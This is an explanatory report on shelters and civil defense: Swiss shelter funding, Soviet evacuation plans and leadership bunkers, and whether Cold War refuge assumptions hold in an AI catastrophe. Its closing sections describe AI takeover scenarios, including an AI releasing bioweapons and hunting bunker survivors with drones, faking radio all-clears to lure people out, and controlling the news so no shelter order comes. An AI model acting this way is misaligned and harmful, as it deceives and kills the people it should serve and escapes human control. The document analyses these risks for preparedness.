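The revised civil protection ordinance, in force since January 1, 2026, raised the fee, which had ranged from CHF 400 to 800, and extended the duty to build shelters or pay to conversions and extensions that add living space. Cantons short of shelter places can now require shelters in smaller buildings. Public shelters without bunks and toilets must get them. Once an inspection finds that a shelter is 40 years old, its blower, filters and seals must be replaced within five years. Because inspections may be ten years apart, these parts might not be replaced until the shelter is 55.

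The accompanying CHF 220 million is for about 200 command posts and civil defense stations, at CHF 1.1 million each over 15 years from 2027, although news reports described it as money for upgrading the nation's bunkers. BABS's *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* confirms that the government approved the necessary increases in October 2025. Household shelters depend on the fee funds, which held about CHF 880 million at the end of 2022.

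BABS thinks the funding is enough if cantons spread out the work, but this is disputed. New ventilation for the 270,000 larger shelters would cost at least CHF 0.9 billion to 1.4 billion. Replacing 700,000 places from the smallest shelters would add CHF 350 million to 700 million, even at the low price of converted command posts. If the funds grew at their old rate, they would have about CHF 1.5 billion to 1.6 billion over 15 years, which roughly matches these costs, and the higher fee will help. But the money is unevenly spread. At the end of 2021, the canton of Valais had CHF 118 million and Basel-Stadt had less than CHF 3 million. Most cantons objected to covering any shortfall themselves. The homeowners' association thought the new fee was too high and proposed CHF 465 to 930.

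### For and against

Supporters argue that the shelters are the population's only physical protection, and that letting them decay and rebuilding later would cost several times more than maintaining them and take decades. This is a good reason to maintain the shelters if the country wants them, but it doesn't show that the country should want them. Supporters also cite the shelters' replacement value of CHF 12 billion, which matters only if the country would replace them.

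Critics have long said that the system prepares for the wrong disaster. In December 1986, weeks after a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse near Basel, a member of parliament filed a motion (reproduced in Entscheidsuche's *Zivilschutz und Umweltkatastrophen*, 1987) to turn civil defense into protection against environmental catastrophes. The government has since moved partway in that direction and wants large public shelters to double as emergency housing.

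The war in Ukraine exposed another weakness, which is that shelter places are near people's homes. Many people still commute in a country under occasional air attack, and they can't reach a shelter an hour away by train in time. BABS is working on a separate plan for commuters. Its overall strategy, the *Dachstrategie Schutzbauten*, also considers a conflict that severely restricts work and daily life, in which more people would presumably be at home.

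The Swiss shelters do not depend on secrecy. The building standard is public, and anyone who has lived in a Swiss apartment block has probably seen the shelter door. Besides the concrete, the occupants' low value as targets protects them. An average shelter holds 25 people, and an enemy with a limited number of warheads would use them on airfields and headquarters. For conventional weapons, BABS says that the shelters protect against most effects of fighting as long as nobody deliberately targets them. An attacker that wanted to kill the residents themselves, and had the means to go from building to building, would already know where the shelters are.

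## Soviet civil defense

Soviet planners decided they could not give everyone a place in a shelter, as Switzerland set out to do. In a 1965 article in a secret military journal, translated by the CIA as *Civil Defense in a Missile/Nuclear War* (1976), Marshal Vasily Chuikov, who took charge of Soviet civil defense in 1961, wrote that shelters could not protect the whole population in a modern war. People who were not working should therefore leave the cities secretly before it began. Leaders would have bunkers, essential workers would have blast shelters near their jobs, and almost everyone else would need several days' notice to evacuate.

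### Officers, factories and lessons

Military officers ran the service from 1961, though the CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986), a secret assessment by several American agencies, dates the Defense Ministry's control to 1971. The head of every workplace or other organization was also its chief of civil defense. By the mid-1980s the service had 59 military units with 34,000 troops, and would have had 105,000 troops in wartime. More than 25 million civilians officially belonged to rescue and repair teams, but many did little.

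Civil defense training was compulsory. In the early 1960s, every city dweller aged 16 to 55 was due to take an 18-hour course on nuclear attack and behavior in shelters, according to Time's *Russia*. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) notes that the program was also a way to instill patriotism and discipline. Students shortened *grazhdanskaya oborona*, the Russian for civil defense, to *grob*, which means coffin. By 1986, the CIA believed that the average citizen ignored the lectures and treated exercises as a chance to socialize, but would probably obey orders in a crisis.

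### The CIA's 1978 assessment

The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) was an unclassified summary of a much longer secret study. In April 1977, the State Department's intelligence bureau asked Secretary of State Cyrus Vance to stop the publication of such a paper, according to a memo in the CIA's files (1977).

The analysts counted more than 100,000 full-time civil defense staff. They believed hardened command posts could hold virtually all of about 110,000 leaders, 40,000 of whom were members of that staff. More than 15,000 blast shelters could hold 10 million people at one square meter per person, or 20 million at half a square meter. This was 10 to 20 percent of the population of cities with more than 100,000 people. Shelters at key workplaces could hold 12 to 24 percent of the workforce, or twice that share of the remaining workers if half had already left.

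The CIA could not estimate the total cost of Soviet civil defense. It priced only staff pay, the military units and blast shelter construction, which came to about 400 million rubles in 1976, less than 1 percent of Soviet defense spending. It estimated that the same people, units and shelters would have cost about $2 billion in the United States.

The $2 billion figure gives a fair idea of the program's size but greatly overstates its burden on the Soviet economy, where labor was cheap. Manpower made up about 40 percent of the ruble cost, or 160 million rubles, but about 70 percent of the dollar cost, or $1.4 billion. The CIA was converting each ruble of manpower into almost $9 and each ruble of everything else into $2.50. The 1986 assessment priced a slightly longer list at 470 million rubles, or $4.5 billion. American inflation accounts for most of the increase in dollars.

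The CIA estimated casualties by simulating an American retaliatory strike on military and economic targets after a Soviet first strike. It counted people killed or injured within a month by the explosions and early fallout.

| Soviet time to prepare | Killed or injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| A few hours or less | Well over 100 million | More than half of these |
| Two to three days | Less than half as many | Less than half as many |
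| A week or more | Low tens of millions | About half of these |

Most of the improvement came from evacuation. The CIA thought moving most of the urban population would take two or three days on average, and up to a week for the largest cities. But it had no evidence that any large city had practiced moving its people.

The simulation also favored the Soviet Union. It assumed that the United States would not aim at people and that American forces would stay on normal alert while the Soviets spent a week evacuating their cities. It excluded deaths from hunger, disease or untreated injuries after the first month.

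The CIA expected shelters to cover 15 to 30 percent of the urban population by 1985, but the 1986 assessment put coverage at 11.2 percent. The later figure includes smaller towns, which had fewer shelters, but even cities of more than a million people had places for only 16.9 percent of their residents. Evacuation would have involved about 92 million people from as many as 331 cities. The new estimates put immediate casualties at 162 million or more if the Soviet Union did almost nothing to protect civilians, and at 30 million or more if it carried out its shelter and evacuation plans in full.

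### Could the Soviet Union survive and win?

Thomas K. Jones, a manager at Boeing, thought that Soviet preparations had already upset the nuclear balance. He told a U.S. congressional committee in November 1976 that Soviet industry could recover from a nuclear war in two to four years, while American industry would need about 12. He thought war was less likely than a series of American concessions, because in a crisis the Soviet Union could carry out its civil defense plans and leave the United States with far more to lose.

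Part of the evidence came from explosives tests. Boeing's team followed Soviet manuals for protecting factory machines, then improved on them by packing the machines in metal chips and covering them with soil. At White Sands, New Mexico, in October 1976, the team exposed several machines to a blast equivalent to 500 tons of TNT. A large grinding machine survived 200 psi with a slight dent. A minibike exposed to 600 psi, the pressure Cheyenne Mountain is usually said to withstand, could still be driven after it was dug out.

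The tests showed that a buried machine could survive, but not that the Soviets would bury their factory machines in time or have electricity afterward. Jones also said that more than three-quarters of new Soviet industry was outside the large cities and that planners spaced factories apart. But the CIA found that new plants often stood next to old ones and that builders had filled the open ground between fuel tanks with more tanks. The CIA's finding deserves more weight because the agency drew on secret sources.

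The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) published a much gloomier estimate of Soviet prospects in December 1978. A congressional study reproduced by Atomic Archive compares it with Boeing's. The table converts Boeing's percentages to numbers using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

| Source | Assumptions | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing | Full evacuation, hasty shelters | 2%, or 5 million |
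| Boeing | One day's walk from the cities, simple shelters | 4%, or 10 million |
| Boeing | Full evacuation, no fallout protection | 8%, or 21 million |
| Boeing | One day's walk, no shelters | 27%, or 70 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation | 25 million to 35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, with the United States targeting evacuees | About 50 million |
| ACDA | The same, with reserve weapons exploded on the ground | 70 million to 85 million |

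Boeing's estimates vary by a factor of 14, depending on how far people got and whether they dug shelters. In tests by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, American families with tools and instructions built adequate fallout shelters in 24 to 36 hours. Frozen or muddy ground would have made shelters much harder to build. According to Atomic Archive, mud also made many Soviet roads impassable in spring and autumn. An evacuation in January would have exposed millions to bitter cold.

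Retargeting could also have undone much of the benefit. Boeing assumed that a day's walk would spread a city's people over a circle with a 30-mile radius, or about 7,300 square kilometers. By the Swiss figures, a one-megaton ground burst produces an overpressure of 1 bar or more over only 21 square kilometers, less than 0.3 percent of that circle, so blast alone would have been an inefficient way to kill evacuees in shelters. Fallout spreads much farther, which is why ACDA's highest estimate assumes ground bursts.

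In Jones's crisis scenario, an evacuation could frighten the United States into concessions only if Americans saw it, but then they would also put more bombers and submarines on alert. ACDA calculated that blast shelters might cut deaths by a fifth, and that these extra weapons could cancel the gain. According to the 1986 assessment, Soviet leaders probably worried that an evacuation might provoke an American first strike. They could have disguised part of it, for example by sending children away to "summer camp," but they could not have hidden the movement of 92 million people.

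The Federation of American Scientists asked in 1977 why a government planning to start and survive a nuclear war would have agreed not to build missile defenses around its cities. The intelligence agencies never fully settled the matter. In 1977 the State Department took a "more relaxed view" than the others, according to the National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977). In 1986 it still saw no sign that Soviet leaders thought the program made more than a marginal difference. The other agencies believed the program mattered more to Soviet leaders, but the CIA had concluded in 1978 that it would not embolden those leaders to risk a nuclear attack.

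Jones joined the Reagan administration's Defense Department. In 1982 he told a Los Angeles Times reporter that everybody would make it if there were enough shovels to go around. The remark brought widespread ridicule and a summons to the Senate, according to his Truthdig obituary, *Thomas K. Jones, Arms Negotiator Who Made the Derided ‘Enough Shovels’ Remark*.

### Evidence from Soviet archives and emergencies

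The historian Edward Geist studied Soviet archival records from 1945 to 1962 and found that shelters took most of the civil defense budget and existed in significant numbers, but were too few and too primitive to protect the population from an all-out attack (abstract in Sovietologist, *My Article on Soviet Civil Defense*, 2012). His findings support neither the alarmists nor those who thought the program was mostly propaganda. *Armageddon Insurance* (Geist 2019) continues the history to 1991 using Russian and Ukrainian archives.

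Former Soviet officials interviewed for the Pentagon said that the military ignored the environmental effects of nuclear war before the 1970s. It then came to expect "drastic effects on climate," according to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*. Evacuating people for a week would not have protected them from the crop failures that such effects could cause.

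The reactor explosion at Chernobyl on April 26, 1986, tested the system in peacetime. The plant's managers gathered in a civil defense bunker under the administration building, and the plant's civil defense chief, Serafim Vorobyov, took alarming radiation readings within hours. The director left the highest ones out of his first written report. In Pripyat, the workers' town three kilometers away, children went to school and people spent a warm Saturday outdoors. The evacuation began about 36 hours after the explosion, and some 1,200 buses took nearly all of the town's 49,000 residents away in about three hours.

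Drivers and police could empty a small city like Pripyat quickly, but officials were slow to admit that it had to be evacuated. After a nuclear bomb, a person who stayed outdoors in heavy fallout for as long as that delay would already have received about three-quarters of the dose they would get over two weeks. Pripyat was also an easy case because its roads were undamaged and buses could come from Kyiv, a large city nearby. Moving 92 million people at 41 to a bus, as in Pripyat, would have taken more than 2 million busloads, although many would have gone by train or on foot.

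Two years later, an air-raid alert went off by accident in Perm, an industrial city near the Urals. Time's *Moscow's Secret Plans* reports that hundreds of thousands of people ran for the shelters and that many found them locked, flooded or full of mosquitoes. The CIA's coverage estimates counted the shelter places the Soviets had built, whether or not people could get into them without advance notice.

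### The deep bunkers

Leaders had much better protection. The CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983) lists 179,000 officials whom the government would need in a nuclear war, and estimates that relocation sites for them had cost 8 billion to 16 billion rubles since the 1950s. Building the same sites in the United States would have cost $28 billion to $56 billion in 1981 dollars, or roughly $100 billion to $200 billion today. Spread over 30 years, the ruble figure is 270 million to 530 million a year, about as much as the total in the CIA's 1986 estimate of annual civil defense spending, which left these sites out.

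In 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci publicly described the Moscow bunkers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Underground Shelters Built for Soviet Leaders*, a Pentagon report he released the same day put some of them hundreds of yards deep and described a secret subway to Vnukovo airfield, 17 miles from the city. The Pentagon was seeking money for new weapons, so it had a reason to make the bunkers sound formidable. But the secret 1986 assessment, which was not written to persuade the public, also describes deep complexes under Moscow connected by special subway lines.

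| Site | Better-supported claims | Unconfirmed or unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Sharapovo and Chekhov, near Moscow | Deep command complexes for the national leadership | Internal layout and supplies |
| Special subway in Moscow | Lines connecting deep complexes | Full route and present condition |
| Ramenki, in southwest Moscow | A large leadership bunker, according to Soviet press and Pentagon reports | Size, capacity and stocks |
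| Kosvinsky Mountain, in the Urals | A command post, according to a 1997 American intelligence report | Internal layout |
| Yamantau Mountain, in the Urals | Very large excavations | Purpose |

The best-known claims about Ramenki come from a KGB officer who said he had helped build it. He told a Soviet newspaper that it covered 500 acres, could shelter 120,000 people and had food for up to 30 years. That would make it 100 times the area of the complex inside Cheyenne Mountain. At a pound of dry food a day, 120,000 people would eat about 650,000 tons in 30 years, four times the weight of everything the United States put in its public fallout shelters. A 1991 Pentagon report gave a more believable combined figure of 10,000 people for two bunkers under Moscow.

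Lewis cites that Pentagon report as evidence for Ramenki in *The Mineshaft Gap*. But Richelson points out in *Underground Facilities* (2012) that the report's mention of an enormous bunker beside Moscow State University came from the Soviet press. The report and the press account are therefore not independent, and both may go back to the same officer.

General Eugene Habiger, who commanded American nuclear forces in the 1990s, said his staff had no clue what the Russians were doing at Yamantau. Lewis writes that the site now appears abandoned.

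### Finding the bunkers

Analysts can estimate the size of an underground bunker by using satellite photographs to estimate the volume of rock dug out of it. Crews building the American bunker at Cheyenne Mountain removed nearly 700,000 tons of granite, or about 235,000 cubic meters. Broken rock takes up perhaps 50% more space than solid rock, so a heap ten meters high would have covered about nine acres. Analysts also look for tunnel entrances, new roads and rail lines, and support buildings. *Hardened Central Command Facilities, Moskva Area, USSR* (1966), a report by the National Photographic Interpretation Center, covers several sites that American analysts had identified from photographs by September 1966.

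Analysts can rarely tell from a photograph what a tunnel is for, but its communications can help identify its purpose. A command post needs antennas and cables, and intercepted signals may indicate who uses it. Soviet engineers built radio masts that could retract into concrete shafts, and American analysts found these in satellite photographs. Later researchers studied ways to detect the vibration, magnetic fields and waste heat of underground machinery. The 1983 study also relied heavily on people who had worked in the Soviet system. Exercises also exposed sites. A former KGB official told Time that American rehearsals for a nuclear attack had "helped us a great deal" in finding American bunkers.

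### Reaching them

For years, the United States planned to attack deep bunkers with the B53, a nine-megaton bomb that could destroy facilities 750 feet down, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Birth of a Nuclear Bomb* (2005). The Reagan administration had retired the B53 but brought it back in 1987 to use against Soviet underground sites, even though officials knew it did not meet modern safety standards. Ramenki, which the KGB officer said was 230 to 395 feet deep, would have been within its reach.

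A bomb that explodes on the surface loses most of its energy to the air. If it explodes a few meters underground, much more of the energy goes into the ground as shock. The B61-11, which replaced the B53 in 1997, has a hardened steel case so that it can penetrate the ground before exploding. Its yield is 400 kilotons, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Video Shows Earth-Penetrating Capability of B61-12 Nuclear Bomb* equates its ground shock to that of a surface burst of 6 to 10 megatons.

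The government budgeted about $37.5 million to convert 50 existing bombs into B61-11s, or $750,000 each. Carlucci had promised weapons that could destroy the bunkers "at a fraction of the cost" of building them. That was true of the conversion budget, which leaves out the original bombs and the stealth bombers that carry them. But a Pentagon review in 2001 found that the B61-11 could not survive burrowing into many types of ground where hardened bunkers are found.

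The Soviet Union also built relocation sites to protect its leaders. The 1986 assessment counts more than 1,000 outside the cities, about 275 of them vital to fighting a war. Most of the hardened underground sites would have survived unless the United States had found them and hit each one with several accurate, high-yield weapons.

### After the Soviet Union

In the 1990s the Russian government moved civil defense into a new emergencies ministry, which also responds to natural disasters. Many public shelters decayed. In the shelter under Moscow State University, water flooded some rooms and thieves took more than half of the planks from the bunks. Moscow had already put gyms and storerooms in some shelters during the 1980s, and it later rented space to private businesses. In The Moscow Times' *Moscow's Latest Trend*, an official said the city would never sell the shelters, because a private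 owner might stand at the entrance in an emergency and charge three dollars to get in.

The government looked after the leaders' bunkers better. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2011 and 2012 that Russia was upgrading its huge underground command sites, and Lewis cites 2016 reports of work on dozens more.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 renewed demand for public shelters, mostly against drones, shells and conventional missiles. In Belgorod, near the border, officials placed small prefabricated concrete shelters on streets and at bus stops. In November 2024 a research institute of the emergencies ministry announced mass production of the KUB-M, a mobile shelter resembling a shipping container. It is meant to protect 54 people for 48 hours from dangers including nuclear blast and fallout, whereas American fallout shelters in the Cold War were stocked for two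 weeks.

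## How the Cold War assumptions fare in an AI catastrophe

The American, Swiss and Soviet shelters never faced the nuclear war their builders feared. People used them for purposes ranging from tracking missiles to storing wine.

| Case | Threat | People protected | Cost | Endurance | Secrecy | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenbrier | Attack on Washington | About 1,100 | $14 million | About six weeks of fuel | Secret until 1992 | None |
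| Cheyenne Mountain | Nuclear explosion nearby | NORAD's warning staff | $142 million | About a month of power | Public | Main center until 2008, backup since |
| Airborne command posts | Missiles aimed at fixed headquarters | 20 to 45 per early aircraft | $13 billion for the next generation | Up to 72 hours | Public, but position unknown | Continuous flights, 1961–1990 |
| Raven Rock and Mount Weather | Attack on Washington | Several thousand each | No reliable total | About a month | Mount Weather exposed in 1974 | September 11, 2001, and after |
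| Doomsday Project | Six months of nuclear war | Teams of 40 to 60 | $8 billion | Six months planned, one month for its vehicles | Exposed in 1991 | Exercises |
| American fallout shelters | Fallout | 103 million stocked spaces in 1970 | $979 million for all civil defense, 1962–1970 | Two weeks planned, perhaps one in practice | Public | None |
| Swiss shelters | Nuclear, chemical and conventional attack | About 9 million | Over CHF 12 billion to replace | Weeks at most | Public | Cellars and exercises |
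| Soviet shelters | Attack on cities | 11 percent of city residents in 1986 | 470 million rubles a year, with staff | Unclear | Known to residents | A false alarm in 1988 |
| Soviet leaders' sites | Attack on the leadership | Up to 179,000 officials | 8 billion to 16 billion rubles | Unknown | Secret, partly found by satellite | None known |

Apart from one unconfirmed claim about a bunker in Moscow, nobody planned a stay of more than six months.

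### What the planners took for granted

Cold War planners saw no need to prepare for more than six months because of how they expected a nuclear war to go. They made seven assumptions about it, though few shelters depended on all seven.

- The danger would fade on a known schedule. American shelters were to hold two weeks of crackers because most of the fallout would have decayed by then.
- The enemy would run out of weapons. Even the Doomsday Project's war ended after six months.
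- Warning would come. Congress needed at least four hours to reach the Greenbrier, and the largest Soviet cities needed up to a week to empty.
- The enemy would not know where the shelter was, or would not think it worth a weapon. The Greenbrier relied on being unknown and the Swiss cellars on being unimportant.
- People inside could trust the messages and codes they received.
- The staff would arrive, in most cases without their families.
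- A society would survive outside. The Federal Reserve's wall of banknotes would have been useless without people to spend them.

Cheyenne Mountain needed few of these, because its crew was already inside and had done its main job once the warning went out.

### Pursuit, indifference and aftermath

Experts mostly worry that people will cause an AI catastrophe by turning very powerful AI into a weapon or by losing control of it, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). For someone in a shelter, the cause matters less than whether a dangerous AI is still running afterward and what it does about survivors. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers events that kill "all or almost all" humans, and a refuge is useful only in the "almost all" cases.

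In the pursuit case, an AI stays active and searches for survivors. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, has an ending like this. An AI named Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them silently infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few people left, including "preppers in bunkers."

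In the indifference scenario, an AI stays in control but ignores the survivors. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an article on the AI risk question-and-answer site AISafety.info, argues that an AI might not bother to hunt people in remote places, but that they would die anyway from the side effects of its industry, which could cover the Earth's surface with factories and power plants and scorch it with waste heat.

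In an aftermath scenario, AI causes a disaster, such as a pandemic or an infrastructure collapse, but no hostile AI remains active. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, published by Marine Corps University, describes a scenario in which American and Chinese AIs destroy each other in May 2030. Within hours, nearly all advanced technology stops working, and people are left with roughly seventeenth-century technology.

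Whether survivors would have to evade the AI or only cope with the aftermath may depend on how well it can manage without people. AI Impacts, a research group, pointed out in an older post that an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who run its power plants, and so would destroy itself. That protection may not last. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra defines self-sufficient AI as systems with their own mines, factories, chip plants and robots, able to keep growing with no human labor. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Cotra considers this plausible within five to ten years.

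An AI that attacked before then could keep running only for a limited time. Data centers usually keep only a few days of fuel for their generators, and even a network with its own solar panels would eventually run out of spare parts. The Greenbrier's six weeks of fuel might have been enough to outlast data centers running on generators. John Clark Levin doubts that a rogue AI would be careful enough to wait. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, a series of posts from 2026, he observes that when today's systems defy people, they have usually lapsed into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona.

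The next table gives a rough verdict on each assumption.

| Assumption | Pursuit | Indifference | Aftermath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger fades on a known schedule | No | No, it may grow | Often, but the schedule may be unknown |
| Enemy's weapons run out | No, if the AI can make more | No attack, but industry keeps expanding | Yes |
| Warning comes | Probably not | Probably | Sometimes |
| Site unknown or not worth a weapon | Only while unknown | Until the AI needs the land | Yes, except against other survivors |
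| Messages and codes can be trusted | No | Doubtful | Mostly |
| Staff arrive | Only those already inside | Probably | Yes, but perhaps infected |
| A society survives outside | No | Not an independent one | Probably |

### Waiting out a danger that does not fade

Waiting in a fallout shelter works because the total dose is finite. Under the decay formula that American planners used, the dose a person would receive outdoors from hour $a$ onward, with no end date, is

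$$\int_a^{\infty} R_1\,t^{-1.2}\,dt = 5R_1\,a^{-0.2}$$

Very heavy fallout, giving off 1,000 roentgens an hour one hour after the explosion, would produce a total outdoor dose of 5,000 roentgens. Someone who never left a shelter with a protection factor of 40 would receive 125 roentgens, however long they stayed there, and more than two-thirds of that would come in the first two weeks.

Now suppose that an AI has the same chance $p$ of finding a refuge every year. The chance that the refuge is still hidden after $n$ years is

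$$S(n) = (1-p)^n$$

| Yearly chance of discovery | Still hidden after 10 years | 25 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 78% | 61% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% | 0.4% | about 0.001% | effectively zero |

If the risk of discovery is 5 percent a year, the refuge will more likely than not be found within 14 years, and it has about an 8 percent chance of lasting 50. Even odds of lasting 50 years would require a yearly risk below 1.4 percent. Nobody knows the real figure for any refuge. But over an indefinite stay, any constant risk brings the chance of survival toward zero, so more food or concrete can only delay the refuge's loss.

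The risk of being found could fall over time, for example if the AI searched the most likely places first and then put less effort into searching. If the risk were 5 percent a year at the end of the first year and then fell as fallout radiation does, in proportion to $t^{-1.2}$ with $t$ in years, a refuge not found in the first year would have a 78 percent chance of never being found.

The risk of discovery could also rise over time. In *AI 2027*, the robot economy doubles in about a year or less. If the chance of discovery is 0.1 percent in the first year and doubles every year along with the number of robots, the refuge has a 57 percent chance of lasting nine years and a 28 percent chance of lasting ten.

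More refuges would help if an AI had to find each one separately. If each refuge faced a 5 percent yearly risk, the chance that at least one would last 50 years is about 55 percent with 10 refuges and 91 percent with 30. These figures are optimistic because the same builder, supplier or list of members could lead an AI to all of them. Cold War planners had a similar problem, since each department formed three emergency teams but all three lived near Washington.

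### Food for a stay with no end date

An adult needs about 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, so 1,000 people would eat

$$1{,}000 \times 0.6 \times 365 = 219{,}000 \text{ kg}$$

or 219 tonnes a year. A Cold War bunker could easily hold that much. Fifty years of food would weigh almost 11,000 tonnes and, at the density of wheat, take up about 14,000 cubic meters. Stacked two meters high, it would cover two-thirds of the Greenbrier's floor. It would also have to stay edible for 50 years, and most of the crackers in American fallout shelters were rancid after about 15.

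A stay with no end date requires food production. Baum and colleagues compared growing crops with making food chemically and found chemical synthesis more energy-efficient, though the food might be less pleasant.

Growing crops under lamps takes a great deal of power. A person's food supplies about 100 watts. If the lamps and plants together turned 2 percent of the electricity into food, a reasonable rough figure, each person would need 5 kilowatts and 1,000 people would need 5 megawatts. The Greenbrier's fuel, spread over its six weeks, would have supplied about half a megawatt. Running the lamps on diesel would take more than three million gallons a year, so the refuge would need a reactor, a geothermal plant or something similar, and people who could repair it.

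Almost all of those 5 megawatts would end up as heat. Baum and colleagues warn that an underground refuge would overheat unless it could get rid of this heat, and suggest running pipes through the surrounding rock, or building near running groundwater or inside a glacier. If an AI were hunting for survivors, the escaping heat could reveal the refuge's location. An AI that was indifferent to survivors could still make the refuge harder to cool if its industry heated the Earth's surface enough, because the rock would eventually warm up too and a refuge can shed heat only into cooler surroundings.

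An aftermath is much easier to prepare for. If survivors could farm outside within a year or two, a stockpile would get them to the first harvest. But some disasters would last much longer. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation describes industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide that stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. The RAND team estimates that a few hundred million tonnes would make the whole planet uninhabitable. The warming would continue even if the AI responsible had stopped working.

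### Getting inside in time

Radar could detect a missile attack because the attack had a visible beginning. The AI in *AI 2027* waits unusually long before it turns on people, and by then most of them believe that researchers have made AI safe. Anyone who went to a bunker after the first deaths would already be infected. Against an AI that pursues survivors, Jebari's permanently occupied refuge is a much better model than the Greenbrier, and its crews would need a long quarantine before each rotation.

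Keeping a crew inside at all times would also solve the problem of staff who refuse to leave their families, but only for the crew inside that month. A refuge that housed families too would cost more and need a school and a pediatrician. If families stayed outside, a crew member might open the door to an infected spouse.

In the indifference scenario, people would probably have months or years to watch factories spread. They might not use the time well, since an AI that controlled the news could tell them there was nothing to worry about. Swiss planners assumed that a government would order people into the shelters once a crisis became serious enough, but a government that relied on the AI for advice might never give the order.

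In some disasters in the aftermath group, people could take shelter late. If a cyberattack shut down power and transport, the main dangers would be cold, thirst and hunger, which take days or weeks to kill, so people could still walk to a stocked refuge.

A pandemic gives less time, but some evidence suggests that late isolation can work. *Pandemic Refuges* (Baum and Adams, 2023) examines China and Western Australia during COVID-19. *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2022) reports that both places succeeded as refuges for the first two years, and takes this as a sign that a refuge need not be remote or exotic. This is encouraging because whole societies kept a virus out without living underground. But COVID-19 made people visibly ill within days, and nobody had designed it to get past border controls. A pathogen that spread for months without symptoms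 might be inside before anyone closed the border.

### When every shelter is worth a weapon

Being low-value targets protects the Swiss shelters only while weapons are scarce or expensive. In *AI 2027*, AI-run factories produce a million robots a month by the end of 2028. One month's output would be enough to send more than two robots to each of Switzerland's 370,000 shelters.

A bunker's concrete and armored door would still slow robots down, since breaking in takes longer than firing a missile at a building. But Cold War engineers designed the doors to withstand one or a few explosions. They had no reason to plan for a month of drilling, because they did not expect Soviet soldiers to reach the bunkers.

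An indifferent AI would have no reason to drill, at least at first, but its indifference might not last. In the AI 2027 scenario, Consensus-1 builds around people for about three months before deciding that they are in the way. Industry that covered a thousandth of the land and doubled every year would cover all of it in ten years, so a remote location would protect a refuge for less time than it might seem.

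In the aftermath of an AI catastrophe, the people most likely to attack a refuge would be hungry neighbors. Baum and colleagues recommend secrecy mainly for this reason. The Cold War record is more useful on this point, because the Greenbrier's crew also had to hide food and fuel from a town that knew something was there. A refuge could instead win its neighbors over by promising them a share, but it would then need more food.

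### Who is on the radio

Most Cold War plans relied on someone outside to send orders, report on the war or announce that it was over. An AI pursuing survivors could fake such messages to lure them out. Occupants could lose the refuge by believing a false all-clear, whereas ignoring a real one would use up some time and food.

Codes would not guarantee that a message could be trusted. Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) that its model, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. Paper lists of random single-use codes, handed over in person beforehand, do not depend on any mathematical problem that an AI could solve. They would prove that a message came from someone with the list, but that person could still be a prisoner or mistaken.

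Fallout shelters had a simpler safeguard in their radiation meters, which let people check whether they could go out. Refuge crews could do something similar after a pandemic by testing air, water and animals near the entrance. No instrument shows whether an AI is still looking for survivors. A quiet radio band might mean that the AI has stopped working, or only that it no longer communicates by radio. The occupants could send out a scout to find out, but an AI that was still searching could follow the scout back, and the refuge would be lost.

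The problem is milder in the indifference scenario, because an AI that does not care about the refuge has little reason to deceive it. In the aftermath scenario, ordinary precautions should mostly be enough, although bandits might obtain voice-faking software that survives the disaster.

### Whether anyone is left to rejoin

Continuity of government requires a surviving population to govern. Even by the gloomier estimates, tens of millions of Americans and Soviets would have survived a nuclear war, and most other countries would not have been attacked directly. A successor president leaving the bunker at Mount Weather could have expected to find farms, foreign governments and some working factories.

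An AI that pursued survivors would leave nothing outside a refuge to rebuild from, so the refuge would have to contain everything its people needed to start again. Hanson's minimum of a hundred people living close together might preserve the species, but they could not run an industrial economy. They would need rules for settling disputes in a village, and would have little use for chains of succession and prewritten orders.

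In the aftermath case, many people would probably survive, and a refuge could help them rebuild. *Preserving and continuing alignment research through a severe global catastrophe* proposes havens where some people would farm or fish while others continued research on how to keep AI under control. The plan is meant for a collapse that comes before very powerful AI, but it suits this case well. Builders would have to buy and partly populate the havens in advance, and set clear admission rules so that too many newcomers did not ruin the group. The havens would also store existing research, on paper that can last more than 500 years in good conditions and on CDs that might last 50.

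Storing research matters more in preparing for an AI disaster than for a nuclear war, because people who rebuilt their technology might eventually build dangerous AI again. They would need to know what had gone wrong, but the people who understood it best might be dead and the computers that held their work destroyed.

### The argument over refuges

Beckstead gave the standard objection. A refuge helps only if a global catastrophe occurs, its occupants survive the first effects, and they then have advantages that let them help civilization recover when people outside could not do so alone. Beckstead classed runaway AI with alien invasion as "overkill," because such a force "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors."

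The objection is convincing if an AI hunts down survivors, but Beckstead wrote only a couple of sentences about AI and did not consider one that ignored survivors or stopped working. An AI that ignored survivors looks more like another of his categories, very long-term damage to the environment, for which he also thought refuges would help little. A catastrophe after which the AI stopped working could meet all three conditions. Even for disasters of that kind, he doubted that refuges would add much, since many farmers, hunters and isolated peoples would survive most disasters without one, and a refuge's stores would be a tiny share of what was left worldwide. He thought a refuge's real advantage might be that it kept food, tools and skilled people who were used to cooperating in one place.

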